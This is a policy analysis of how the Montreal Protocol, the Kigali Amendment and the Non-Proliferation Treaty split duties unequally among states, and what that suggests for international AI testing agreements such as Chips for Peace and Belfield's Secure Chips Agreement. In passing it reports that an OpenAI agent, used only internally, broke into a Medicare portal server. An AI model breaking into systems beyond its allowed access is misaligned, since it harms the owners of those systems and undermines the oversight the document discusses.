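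The treaty already restricted trade with non-parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Parties also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape these bans by obeying the treaty's limits and reporting its data, so the rule punished countries for their conduct rather than for failing to sign. The treaty researcher Duncan Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose of the trade rules had been to draw countries in or to stop companies from moving production to countries that stayed out.

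The order of events suggests that money mattered a great deal to China and India. Both knew about the trade rules from 1987 but stayed out. According to an Ozone Secretariat record of the talks, China, India, Brazil and Egypt were working out what compliance would cost them before the London meeting. In London the parties budgeted $160 million for the Fund's first three years and promised up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

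But the trade bans were also beginning to take effect in those years, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The ban on CFC exports posed little threat to either country because both made their own CFCs. The ban on products was a bigger worry for China, which hoped to sell refrigerators abroad, than for India, which exported few such goods.

South Korea joined in 1992, but it got neither the delay nor any money because it was over the 0.3 kg limit. It exported a lot of cars and electronics, and most likely joined because it feared for those exports. Money was probably decisive for India, while China probably needed both the money and the trade threat. An AI coalition might therefore need both kinds of inducement, and some proposals would use access to advanced chips as the reward.

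### Growth during the delay, and rich countries on the list

The delay gave producers a reason to expand. Article 5 parties measured their cuts from their average in 1995–97, so a factory that opened in 1993 raised its country's baseline. In those years India made about 22,600 tonnes of CFCs a year and used only about 6,700. It exported most of the rest to other developing countries, although Article 5 grants the delay for "basic domestic needs". China made about 47,000 tonnes a year. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants, some of which had opened after 1987.

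Something similar happened with the replacements. Factories first turned to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, Article 5 countries have produced more HCFCs than they used every year since 2014. The next replacements were HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Most Article 5 parties measure their HFC cuts from their 2020–22 average. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC production and use in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023. One would expect that timing if companies had kept output high until the baseline years ended, but it doesn't prove that they did.

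Some rich countries also ended up with lighter duties. A 2014 list of Article 5 parties, reproduced by FindLaw, includes South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which the parties had excluded in 1993. They could return because a developing country qualified if its use fell below 0.3 kg at any time before 1999. *Decision VI/5* (1994) let such countries use what remained of the ten-year delay and excused them from paying into the Fund, but urged them not to ask the Fund for money for their national programmes.

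The 0.3 kg test could not remove countries as they grew richer, because it measured chemical use, not income. Even the United States would pass it now, since hardly anyone still uses the substances in Annex A. Countries left the list only when they asked to. The titles of the parties' decisions, collected in the Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification*, show five requests to leave, from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia. All five were joining the European Union or had just joined. Seven countries, including South Africa and Georgia, applied to be added to the list. Graduation was therefore about as rare as under Kyoto's fixed list, even though the Montreal Protocol had a numerical test.

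In 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to cut HFCs and split the Article 5 countries in two:

| | Countries outside Article 5 | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| First limit takes effect | 2019 | 2024 | 2028 |
| Final cut | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar is richer per person than most donors to the Fund but has a later deadline than Malawi, so poverty does not explain the list. Most of the ten are very hot countries that wanted more time to find coolants that work in extreme heat, and India expected its use of air conditioning to grow quickly. They also had bargaining power, because the deal would have been weaker without them. As of October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties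 had ratified the amendment.

### The CFC-11 episode

CFC-11 was once a standard gas for making insulating foam. Countries had to stop producing it for such uses by 2010, and they officially reported that they had. But old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, so scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration kept measuring it in the air and expected emissions to fall gradually.

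Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, a rise of about 25%.

Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for part of the slowdown, and demolition of old buildings could release gas from foam more quickly, but neither seemed enough. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. The most likely cause was new, unreported production.

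Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make foam. But the interviews could not show how much CFC-11 China as a whole was emitting.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated how much CFC-11 each region released. They used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record short spikes of pollution when the wind blows from industrial areas, and traced the air to its source with weather models. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

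Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues found that world emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the average for 2008–12. Park and colleagues (2021) traced much of the fall to eastern China. Exposure seems to have worked quickly, but the extra emissions had begun about five years before anyone published evidence of them.

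Nobody has firmly located the rest of the increase. Gosan and Hateruma happened to be downwind of eastern China, but large parts of Africa, South America and Asia have no station close enough to pick up a similar source. By 2025, the parties had selected ten locations for new monitoring, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. In Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on arrangements with the countries that would host the stations and took no decision. The gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is also unexplained.

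This is a reason not to rely on members' reports alone for AI testing. An untested model leaves no trace in the atmosphere that another country could measure. The closest substitute is for another government to test the same model itself, but it cannot do that while a company uses the model only internally, as OpenAI did with the agent in the Medicare breach.

### A grace period and a fund for AI testing

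The ten-year delay was tolerable for CFCs partly because negotiators could calculate the worst case. A country of 50 million that used its full allowance for ten years would consume 150,000 tonnes, and the damage to the ozone layer would build up gradually. Nobody can calculate the maximum harm from an untested AI model, which might help someone build a weapon in its first week of use.

A coalition could still give new members more time if it separated the requirement to have models tested from the requirement to be able to test them. Most countries can't set up a safety institute quickly, because they need to hire scarce evaluators, buy secure computers and pass laws that let officials demand information from developers. A grace period could sensibly cover these steps, along with joint research and detailed reporting in a common format.

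The extra time should not apply to testing a dangerous model that people already use. Suppose Kenya joins and its health ministry wants to put a frontier model into hospitals. From the first day, Kenya could require another member's institute to evaluate the model first. Within three years, it could have its own staff to check that evaluation and run further tests in Swahili. If the ministry was already using a model that nobody had tested for, say, biological misuse, Kenya would have to get it tested promptly or suspend its use.

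A ten-year grace period would be much too long, since developers replace their leading models within months. Two or three years is more plausible, with an end date fixed at the start. The coalition should avoid anything like the 1995–97 baseline, which rewarded expansion during the delay. If a company began training a frontier model in a member state, the duty to have that model tested should apply at once, even if the state still had time left to build its institute. Otherwise the grace period would attract the training runs that most need scrutiny.

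A limit per person would also work badly for AI. If a coalition gave lighter duties to states whose AI data centres used less than 100 watts per person, India, with about 1.4 billion people, could run up to 140 gigawatts of data centres and still qualify. The United Arab Emirates, with around 10 million, would stop qualifying at one gigawatt, roughly the power used by a single very large campus. A model is equally dangerous in either country, so a state's duties should depend on what developers train or run there, regardless of its population.

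Paid help, which the South Centre has already requested, carries over more easily. If a testing fund followed Montreal's rule on incremental costs, it would pay for what a government spends on testing beyond its ordinary use of AI:

| Cost | Would the fund pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training evaluators | Yes | The state would not otherwise employ them |
| Secure computers for tests | Yes | Needed only for evaluation |
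| Tests in local languages | Yes | Developers may not run them |
| An office that receives incident reports | Yes | A new duty of membership |
| The developer's own tests before release | No | Part of the cost of making the product |
| A ministry's subscription to a model | No | The ministry would buy it anyway |

The Montreal Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period, and an AI coalition would have to change that rule. It makes sense for a factory that needs to convert once, but a safety institute has to test new models every year. If funding stopped after the transition, governments would be left with trained staff they couldn't pay.

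The sums need not be large. As an illustration, an institute that employed 30 people at $100,000 a year each and spent $2 million a year on computing would cost $5 million a year. Fifty of them would cost $750 million over three years, slightly more than the Multilateral Fund's latest budget. Ten regional institutes of the same size, each shared by five countries, would cost $150 million over the same period. These figures suggest that sharing institutes would save a great deal of money. It would also spread the few available experts less thinly.

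Governments would still have to agree on who pays. The UN scale would charge Japan and Germany heavily for testing models that mostly come from American and Chinese companies. A levy on frontier developers would shift the cost toward the companies that make the models, but those companies should then have no say in which tests the fund supports. Splitting votes equally between payers and recipients, as Montreal does, would help protect that independence if only governments could vote.

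The coalition should also limit the excuse that Article 5 allows when funding does not arrive. Donors to the latest replenishment fell well short of an expert estimate. If a testing fund fell short in the same way, a poor member could reasonably open its institute late, but it would still have to keep untested frontier models out of its hospitals and ministries.

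## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two classes of state and unequal inspection

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave lighter duties to the strongest states, whereas the climate and ozone treaties gave them to states with fewer resources. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons and decide which facilities to open to inspectors. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection of its whole civilian nuclear industry. Nearly every country has joined on these terms, which helps explain why several proposals for AI use the treaty as a model.

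### What each class owes

The UN General Assembly first formally discussed the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, and governments spent most of the 1960s negotiating a treaty. Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb only in October 1964.

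The main duties are these:

- **Article I:** The five must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them.
- **Article II:** All other members must not make, receive or seek help in making nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** These other members must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. No member, including the five, may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards.
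- **Article IV:** Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it must do so.
- **Article VI:** Every member must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

This is a very pure form of differentiation by status. A state that tests a bomb today does not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. To change the cutoff date, a majority of members would have to agree, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's board. Graduation, which was rare under Kyoto and Montreal, is practically impossible here.

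### Why the others agreed

Safeguards are the checks that IAEA inspectors make on a state's nuclear material, using records, seals, cameras and visits. Under Article III, they are meant to stop states from diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state that may lawfully have nuclear weapons breaks no promise by moving plutonium from a power station to a bomb factory. So the drafters had a reason to exempt the five nuclear-weapon states from inspection, besides those states' power to refuse it.

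West Germany, Italy and Japan, which had or were planning civilian nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would burden their companies and perhaps leak secrets, while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed over the next two decades. These voluntary offers were meant to spread the commercial burden. They gave the IAEA little information about weapons, because the weapons sites stayed closed.

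The five nuclear-weapon states also promised to share civilian nuclear technology under Article IV and to hold disarmament talks under Article VI. Article VI has no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read it as a duty to conclude the talks as well as hold them, but did not set a date.

Most members probably benefited mainly from their neighbours' commitments, which the five nuclear-weapon states could not provide. A government that renounced the bomb got a promise from its neighbours that they had done the same, and inspectors checked that promise. Many members also had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. The treaty was to run for only 25 years at first, with a review conference every five years, so they had not accepted their position permanently.

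### Who gets inspected

| States | Agreement with the IAEA | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, China, France, Britain | Voluntary offer | Selected facilities among those the state has offered |
| India, Israel, Pakistan (outside the treaty) | Item-specific | Only the facilities and material named in the agreement |
| More than 180 other states | Comprehensive | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
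| 99 of those, as of June 2025 | Comprehensive, with a small quantities protocol | Much less, while the state has almost no nuclear material |

The voluntary offers are also weak because the five nuclear-weapon states can withdraw material from safeguards. In its yearly findings on the offers, the IAEA concluded only that the material it had safeguarded in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

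Among states with comprehensive agreements, though, inspection does follow capability. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff identify each route by which a state could get material for a weapon, such as building a secret enrichment plant or diverting fuel from a declared reactor, and estimate how long each would take. Two years or less counts as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. The IAEA checks short routes and routes through sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. It says the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

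A country like Japan, which has plants that handle plutonium, therefore receives far more inspection than Malawi does. Inspection increases with nuclear capability, then drops sharply for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. An AI coalition could base inspection on an estimate of how quickly a member's data centres could train a frontier model, without having to inspect the most capable members less.

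### The small quantities protocol

Most states have no reactor and almost no nuclear material, so full reporting and inspections would have wasted their time and the inspectors'. In 1974 the IAEA therefore drew up a standard protocol that suspends most procedures for them. These states are the nearest nuclear equivalent of a state with no frontier AI developer.

To qualify, a state had to hold less than certain amounts of nuclear material and keep none in a facility such as a reactor. The limits give more weight to material that is closer to what a bomb needs. A state may hold one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the weight is multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin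 Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces this formula from the IAEA's rules of the 1960s. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% therefore counts at 5 × 0.04², or 0.008 of its weight, so a state could hold 125 kilograms of it before reaching the one-kilogram limit. A separate limit of ten tonnes applies to natural uranium.

These amounts are the same for India as for Iceland, unlike Montreal's limit, which was set per person. Not all of them are low. The limit for natural uranium is ten tonnes, which is enough for at least one bomb once enriched, according to Space War's *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia*.

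The procedure had a worse flaw, because the 1974 text suspended both the state's initial report of its nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked it. The IAEA could not verify that a state qualified for the protocol (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation [VCDNP], 2022), so a government got the exemption by claiming to qualify.

#### The 2005 revision

By 2005, diplomats were calling the protocol obsolete because it predated the discovery of covert nuclear work in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Then Saudi Arabia asked for one. It had no reactors, but it was rich and lay across the Gulf from Iran, and PBS (2005) reported that visits by Saudi agents to Pakistan had worried Western governments. The United States and the European Union pressed Saudi Arabia to drop the request or accept fuller inspection. Dawn reported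 that it agreed to accept special inspections only if the other exempted countries did the same.

That point was convenient but also fair, since the IAEA's board could hardly refuse a country a protocol that dozens of others had. The board approved the Saudi agreement on 16 June 2005, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009). At the same meeting, it agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. Three months later it changed the text to fix this, although the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had preferred to abolish the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole*.

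The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the new wording. The last column of this table adds what a similar rule might require of a state with no frontier developer.

| | 1974 text | 2005 text | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States under the limits with no material in a facility | The same, but with no facility built or planned | States with no frontier training and no plans for a data centre able to do it |
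| Initial report | Suspended | Required | A list of large data centres and their main tenants |
| Inspection | Suspended | Allowed | Visits to check the list |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build | As soon as the state approves the data centre |

The 2005 text also solves the problem of graduation, which the negotiators of Kyoto and Montreal failed to do. The exemption ends and the full procedures apply once the state exceeds the limits or decides to build a nuclear facility. No other government has to vote on the change, and the state's wealth does not matter.

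Adopting the new text took much longer than writing it. Each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and a state, so the board could not impose the change. The IAEA reported that 76 states had protocols in force in September 2005. By the end of June 2006, seven had accepted the new terms, according to a later IAEA report. In June 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 still had the old one.

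The IAEA eventually stopped giving those states the benefit of the doubt. For 2024 it reached a conclusion on whether nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use for 175 of the 190 states where it worked. It said the other 15 were all on the 1974 text. It has not accused them of anything, but says it does not know whether their material stayed in peaceful use. In June 2026, the EU's diplomatic service was still urging the remaining states to update or give up their protocols, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. An AI coalition would find it much easier to write the checks into the exemption at the start than to ask for them later.

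#### Saudi Arabia gives up its exemption

Saudi Arabia kept the 1974 text until its protocol ended. In September 2024 it told the IAEA's members that it had asked in July to end the protocol and move to full safeguards. The change took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024).

The likely reason, according to Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, was that a small research reactor in Riyadh was close to starting up. Under the old text, Saudi Arabia could build the whole reactor with inspections suspended, as long as it gave notice before the fuel arrived. Under the revised text, it would have lost the exemption when it decided to build. The equivalent choice for AI is whether a state's duties begin when it approves a very large data centre or when a developer finishes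 training a model there. The earlier date would give the state a year or two to arrange testing before the model exists.

The nuclear comparison is limited because a country with no frontier developer may still use frontier models every day, while a country with no nuclear material has very little of the danger on its soil. A small quantities protocol for AI could therefore suspend only the duties that concern training.

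### How the treaty has worked

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The nine countries that have them today are the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Inspection also sometimes failed. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors checked the material it declared while it ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity.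 According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the agency considers itself able to rule out undeclared material only where a state has accepted both agreements. Still, nine nuclear-armed states is a good result against a forecast of 15 or more, and it would be hard to explain without the treaty.

#### India and North Korea

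India refused to sign the treaty because it thought the two classes of state were unjust. In 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response, and from 1992 the group generally refused nuclear trade with states outside the five unless they had comprehensive safeguards. In September 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India. In return India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

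As a result, inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors, which was a worthwhile gain. But India also got most of the trade that Article IV offers to treaty members, and it kept its nuclear weapons. States that had given up the option of weapons forty years earlier could reasonably wonder what they had gained in return. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not get one, whereas India had the advantage of being a large market and a useful partner against China.

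North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When they asked to see two more sites, it announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, revived it in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the member decides whether they have. A coalition that rewards its members with chips or access to models should expect that some will leave after receiving them.

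#### The ban treaty

Many non-nuclear-weapon states came to believe that the five nuclear-weapon states had no intention of disarming. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but all five still have their arsenals, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. It is best understood as a protest against the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state. Its supporters objected that the nuclear-armed states did not have the same inspection duties, but they did not ask for less inspection of themselves. Members without nuclear weapons must keep the safeguards they already have, and any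 that lack a comprehensive safeguards agreement must conclude one.

#### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's eleventh review conference, held in New York in spring 2026, was the third in a row to end without agreement. On 22 May, after four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page draft and did not put it forward.

Viet said a very important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and complained that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

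*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that review conferences should not focus on single regional disputes, which also sank those of 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. These disputes were regional, but a nuclear-weapon state was a party to each. By the 2026 conference, one such state had also bombed facilities that a non-nuclear-weapon state had placed under inspection, which probably affected how other states saw the bargain. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) found members still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

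Inspection in Iran has suffered too. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said that inspectors had gone almost a year without seeing the sites attacked in June 2025 and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The agency has since taken the matter to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). States still have their duties under the treaty, which remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document.

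### The case for an AI version

Suppose the states that are now home to frontier AI developers could keep training frontier models, while all other members agreed not to and opened their large data centres to inspectors. In return, the other members would get access to the models and help using them.

Such a treaty would start with very few capable states, mainly the United States and China, as the NPT started with five. Every new home state would add another government that might regulate badly, another set of companies in a hurry and another place from which someone could steal a model. If one reckless developer can do worldwide harm, it is better to have two home states than twenty, even if this is unfair to the states left out. Training at the frontier also takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that inspectors would have something large to look for.

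The political argument for unequal terms is even stronger. The United States and China are unlikely to accept the same terms as countries that have no frontier developer, and an agreement without them would cover very few of the models that matter. The NPT shows that governments will join a very unequal treaty if they fear their neighbours more than they resent the great powers. It also kept the number of nuclear-armed states down for more than half a century. No equal treaty on weapons of comparable importance has had to do that.

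### The case against it

Unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to governments, frontier models mostly belong to companies that want as many customers as possible. Some of these companies, including Mistral and several Chinese developers, publish their models' weights. If a home state promised not to transfer frontier AI, as the five nuclear-weapon states did for nuclear weapons in Article I, it would have to forbid part of its own industry's business.

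Models are also easy to copy, whereas nuclear safeguards depend on tracking material that can't be copied. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, inspectors should find 90. If they find 88, two kilograms are unaccounted for. But when someone steals a model by copying it, the original stays in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could track chips, which can't be copied either, and learn about future training, but they wouldn't learn who already had a copy of a model.

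The treaty also relies on a distinction between peaceful and military uses. A country can run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb, although enrichment plants can produce material for both. With AI, a single model may be able to help a chemist develop a medicine and help someone else make a nerve agent. The duty to share technology and the duty to prevent its spread would then apply to the same model.

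The treaty's cutoff date would also be hard to copy for AI. A nuclear explosion is a definite event that other countries can detect, and by January 1967 five states had plainly caused one. No comparable event marks the arrival of a frontier developer, and the list of home states depends on the computing threshold chosen. A date set in advance would encourage companies to rush through a large training run before it, much as the Montreal Protocol's baseline years encouraged factories to expand. Because the frontier moves so fast, a ban on other countries building models as capable as the best of 2026 would soon cover quite ordinary ones.

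Resentment over nuclear weapons was enough to keep India out of the NPT, and resentment over AI would probably be worse. Most countries never wanted a bomb and have lost little by not having one. But their schools, banks and armies use AI every day, and promising never to build the best models would make permanent the dependence on foreign systems that the South Centre already complains about.

These objections seem decisive against permanently dividing states into two classes, those that may build frontier AI and those that may not. The worry about spread remains, and it is a good reason to apply strict testing to every new frontier developer, wherever it appears.

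### If developer home states were exempt from outside testing

A coalition could drop the NPT's ban on development and copy only its pattern of inspection. Members without a frontier developer would accept outside testing, while members with one would decide for themselves what to offer for testing.

Such a coalition would test nearly everything except the models that worried its members. The three most heavily trained models in Epoch AI's count were all American, so if the United States were exempt, no other member would have a right to examine models like these before release. In the Medicare portal case, Australia would have had to open its data centres to inspectors, but only OpenAI and the US government could have examined the agent that broke into its server.

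The drafters' reason for exempting the five nuclear-weapon states from inspection does not apply to AI either. Those states could lawfully have weapons, so inspectors had no unlawful diversion to look for. AI testers want to know whether a model is dangerous or slips out of control. That question is as open in California as in Johor, and the developer itself may not know the answer.

Home states would have a better argument in secrecy. Foreign testers with deep access might steal the weights or learn about cyber capabilities that the home government wants to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a milder form of this problem. Under the IAEA's rules, they must protect commercial secrets, ask only for the information they need, and pass almost nothing on to other governments. German and Japanese companies have operated under these inspections for decades. AI testers would need tighter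 rules, because anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product. Testers could work on the developer's premises and take away their results but no copy of the model.

Johnson's 1967 offer suggests a way to limit exemptions, since it exempted from inspection only facilities with direct significance for national security. A coalition could likewise let a home state withhold from testing a model it built solely for its armed forces. It should not let the state withhold an internal research agent with access to the open internet, or a commercial model just because the army also subscribes to it.

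American developers already give their own government early access to models by agreement. If they extended this to other members' safety institutes, the coalition would have something close to the NPT's voluntary offers, including the right to withdraw. That would be better than nothing and may be all that the United States or China would accept at first. But the other members should then set an end date for the arrangement and require a vote to renew it.

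The NPT had such a date in 1995, when its first 25 years ran out. The non-nuclear-weapon states could have extended it for another fixed period and asked for some disarmament first. Instead, they agreed to make it permanent in exchange for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has still not entered into force, and the United States blocked the Middle East plan in 2015.

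## Proposed AI agreements: who would owe what

Few proposed AI agreements copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's light inspection of the strongest states. Most give every member the same basic duty but treat members differently in other clauses, which cover who inspects, who holds a veto, who may buy chips and who pays. None is in force, but together they contain most of the options for a testing condition.

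### One condition for every jurisdiction

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. They took the idea partly from aviation. The UN's aviation body audits whether a country supervises its airlines properly, and other governments can keep out planes from a country that does not. To get the AI certificate, a state might have to license three things:

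- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, whose developers would file their plans in advance and have the risks assessed, either by their own staff or by outsiders
- the companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems were secure
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, whose operators could not serve unlicensed developers

A deploying state would have to pass these laws too, but they would have almost nothing to regulate. Its main burden would come from trade. Certified states could ban imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require these bans. Governments often fail to punish a treaty violator because each hopes that another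 will do it. If the bans were already in every member's law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

That would be a serious commitment for a country that buys all its AI abroad and has few alternatives. If the United States failed to get a certificate, Kenya would have to give up American models to keep its own certificate. Under the same clause, the United States would risk much less if Kenya failed, because it buys hardly any AI from Kenya.

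Inspection would also differ between states. A state with a large AI industry would supervise its own companies, which would help keep their technical secrets in the country. A state that could not afford a regulator could ask the international organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, while its own courts imposed any penalties. This would make membership affordable for small states, but international inspectors might then examine companies in Malaysia and never those in California. Trager and colleagues also mention an option under which some states would have to accept inspection by the organisation or a leading state before they could trade, though they warn that this would be controversial and could make the certificate less valuable.

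California would still face some scrutiny, because the organisation would judge whether the American regulator was effective, as the Financial Action Task Force does with national controls on money laundering. That is much more scrutiny than the five nuclear-weapon states accepted. But the proposal leaves a large gap because it covers only civilian AI, not models that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

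In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would make sure that frontier systems "developed or deployed within their jurisdiction" met common safety standards. Because this wording covers deployed systems, even a country that only uses frontier models would have to keep out a model that failed the standards, wherever the developer was based.

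The standards would probably begin with tests for specific dangerous abilities before deployment. A model without such abilities would fall outside the agreement, and each state could regulate it as it liked. A deploying state would not have to examine every chatbot on sale, but it would still need somebody's test results to know which models the agreement covered.

Under *Chips for Peace*, the states that gain most from frontier AI would have an extra duty to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, help building their own institutions, and cash. Safety standards would be the same for every member, but the duty to share benefits would depend on a state's capacity, which is close to what the South Centre asked for in Geneva.

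### What a chip condition would ask of a state that trains nothing

Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify each state's rules on frontier AI, and members would not export the most advanced AI chips to uncertified states.

The full text of the paper would restrict only exports of "large quantities" of advanced chips, although the abstract gives the impression that every country would need a certificate to buy any. A country that rents its AI from foreign data centres imports few such chips, so it could ignore the agreement. The condition would affect countries that host data centres or hope to. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent it, because neither had effective rules on frontier AI when he wrote.

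Suppose such a state trains no models of its own but wants chips for a very large data centre. Belfield describes four kinds of domestic rule that governments could develop, and they would affect this state quite differently:

| Domestic rule | What it would mean for a state that trains nothing |
|---|---|
| Notice, and later a risk assessment, before a frontier training run | A law with no immediate use, ready for the day a tenant plans such a run |
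| Protection of models against theft | A real duty wherever a data centre holds copies of frontier models |
| Reports on large data centres and large computing jobs, and later audits | The main duty, and it starts at once |
| Safety tests, and later official approval, before release | A light duty if the state can accept another member's tests |

The state would therefore need a statute, a regulator that understood data centres, and a register of its chips, but not a team able to test a frontier model from scratch. These requirements seem reasonable for a country that can afford tens of thousands of advanced chips.

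It also makes sense to require a country to adopt the training rules before anyone trains there. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries whose weak regulation would attract developers as tax havens attract money. If the rules came only after the first training run, a developer could already have used the country to avoid them. For a similar reason, the IAEA rewrote the small quantities protocol so that duties would begin when a state decided to build a reactor.

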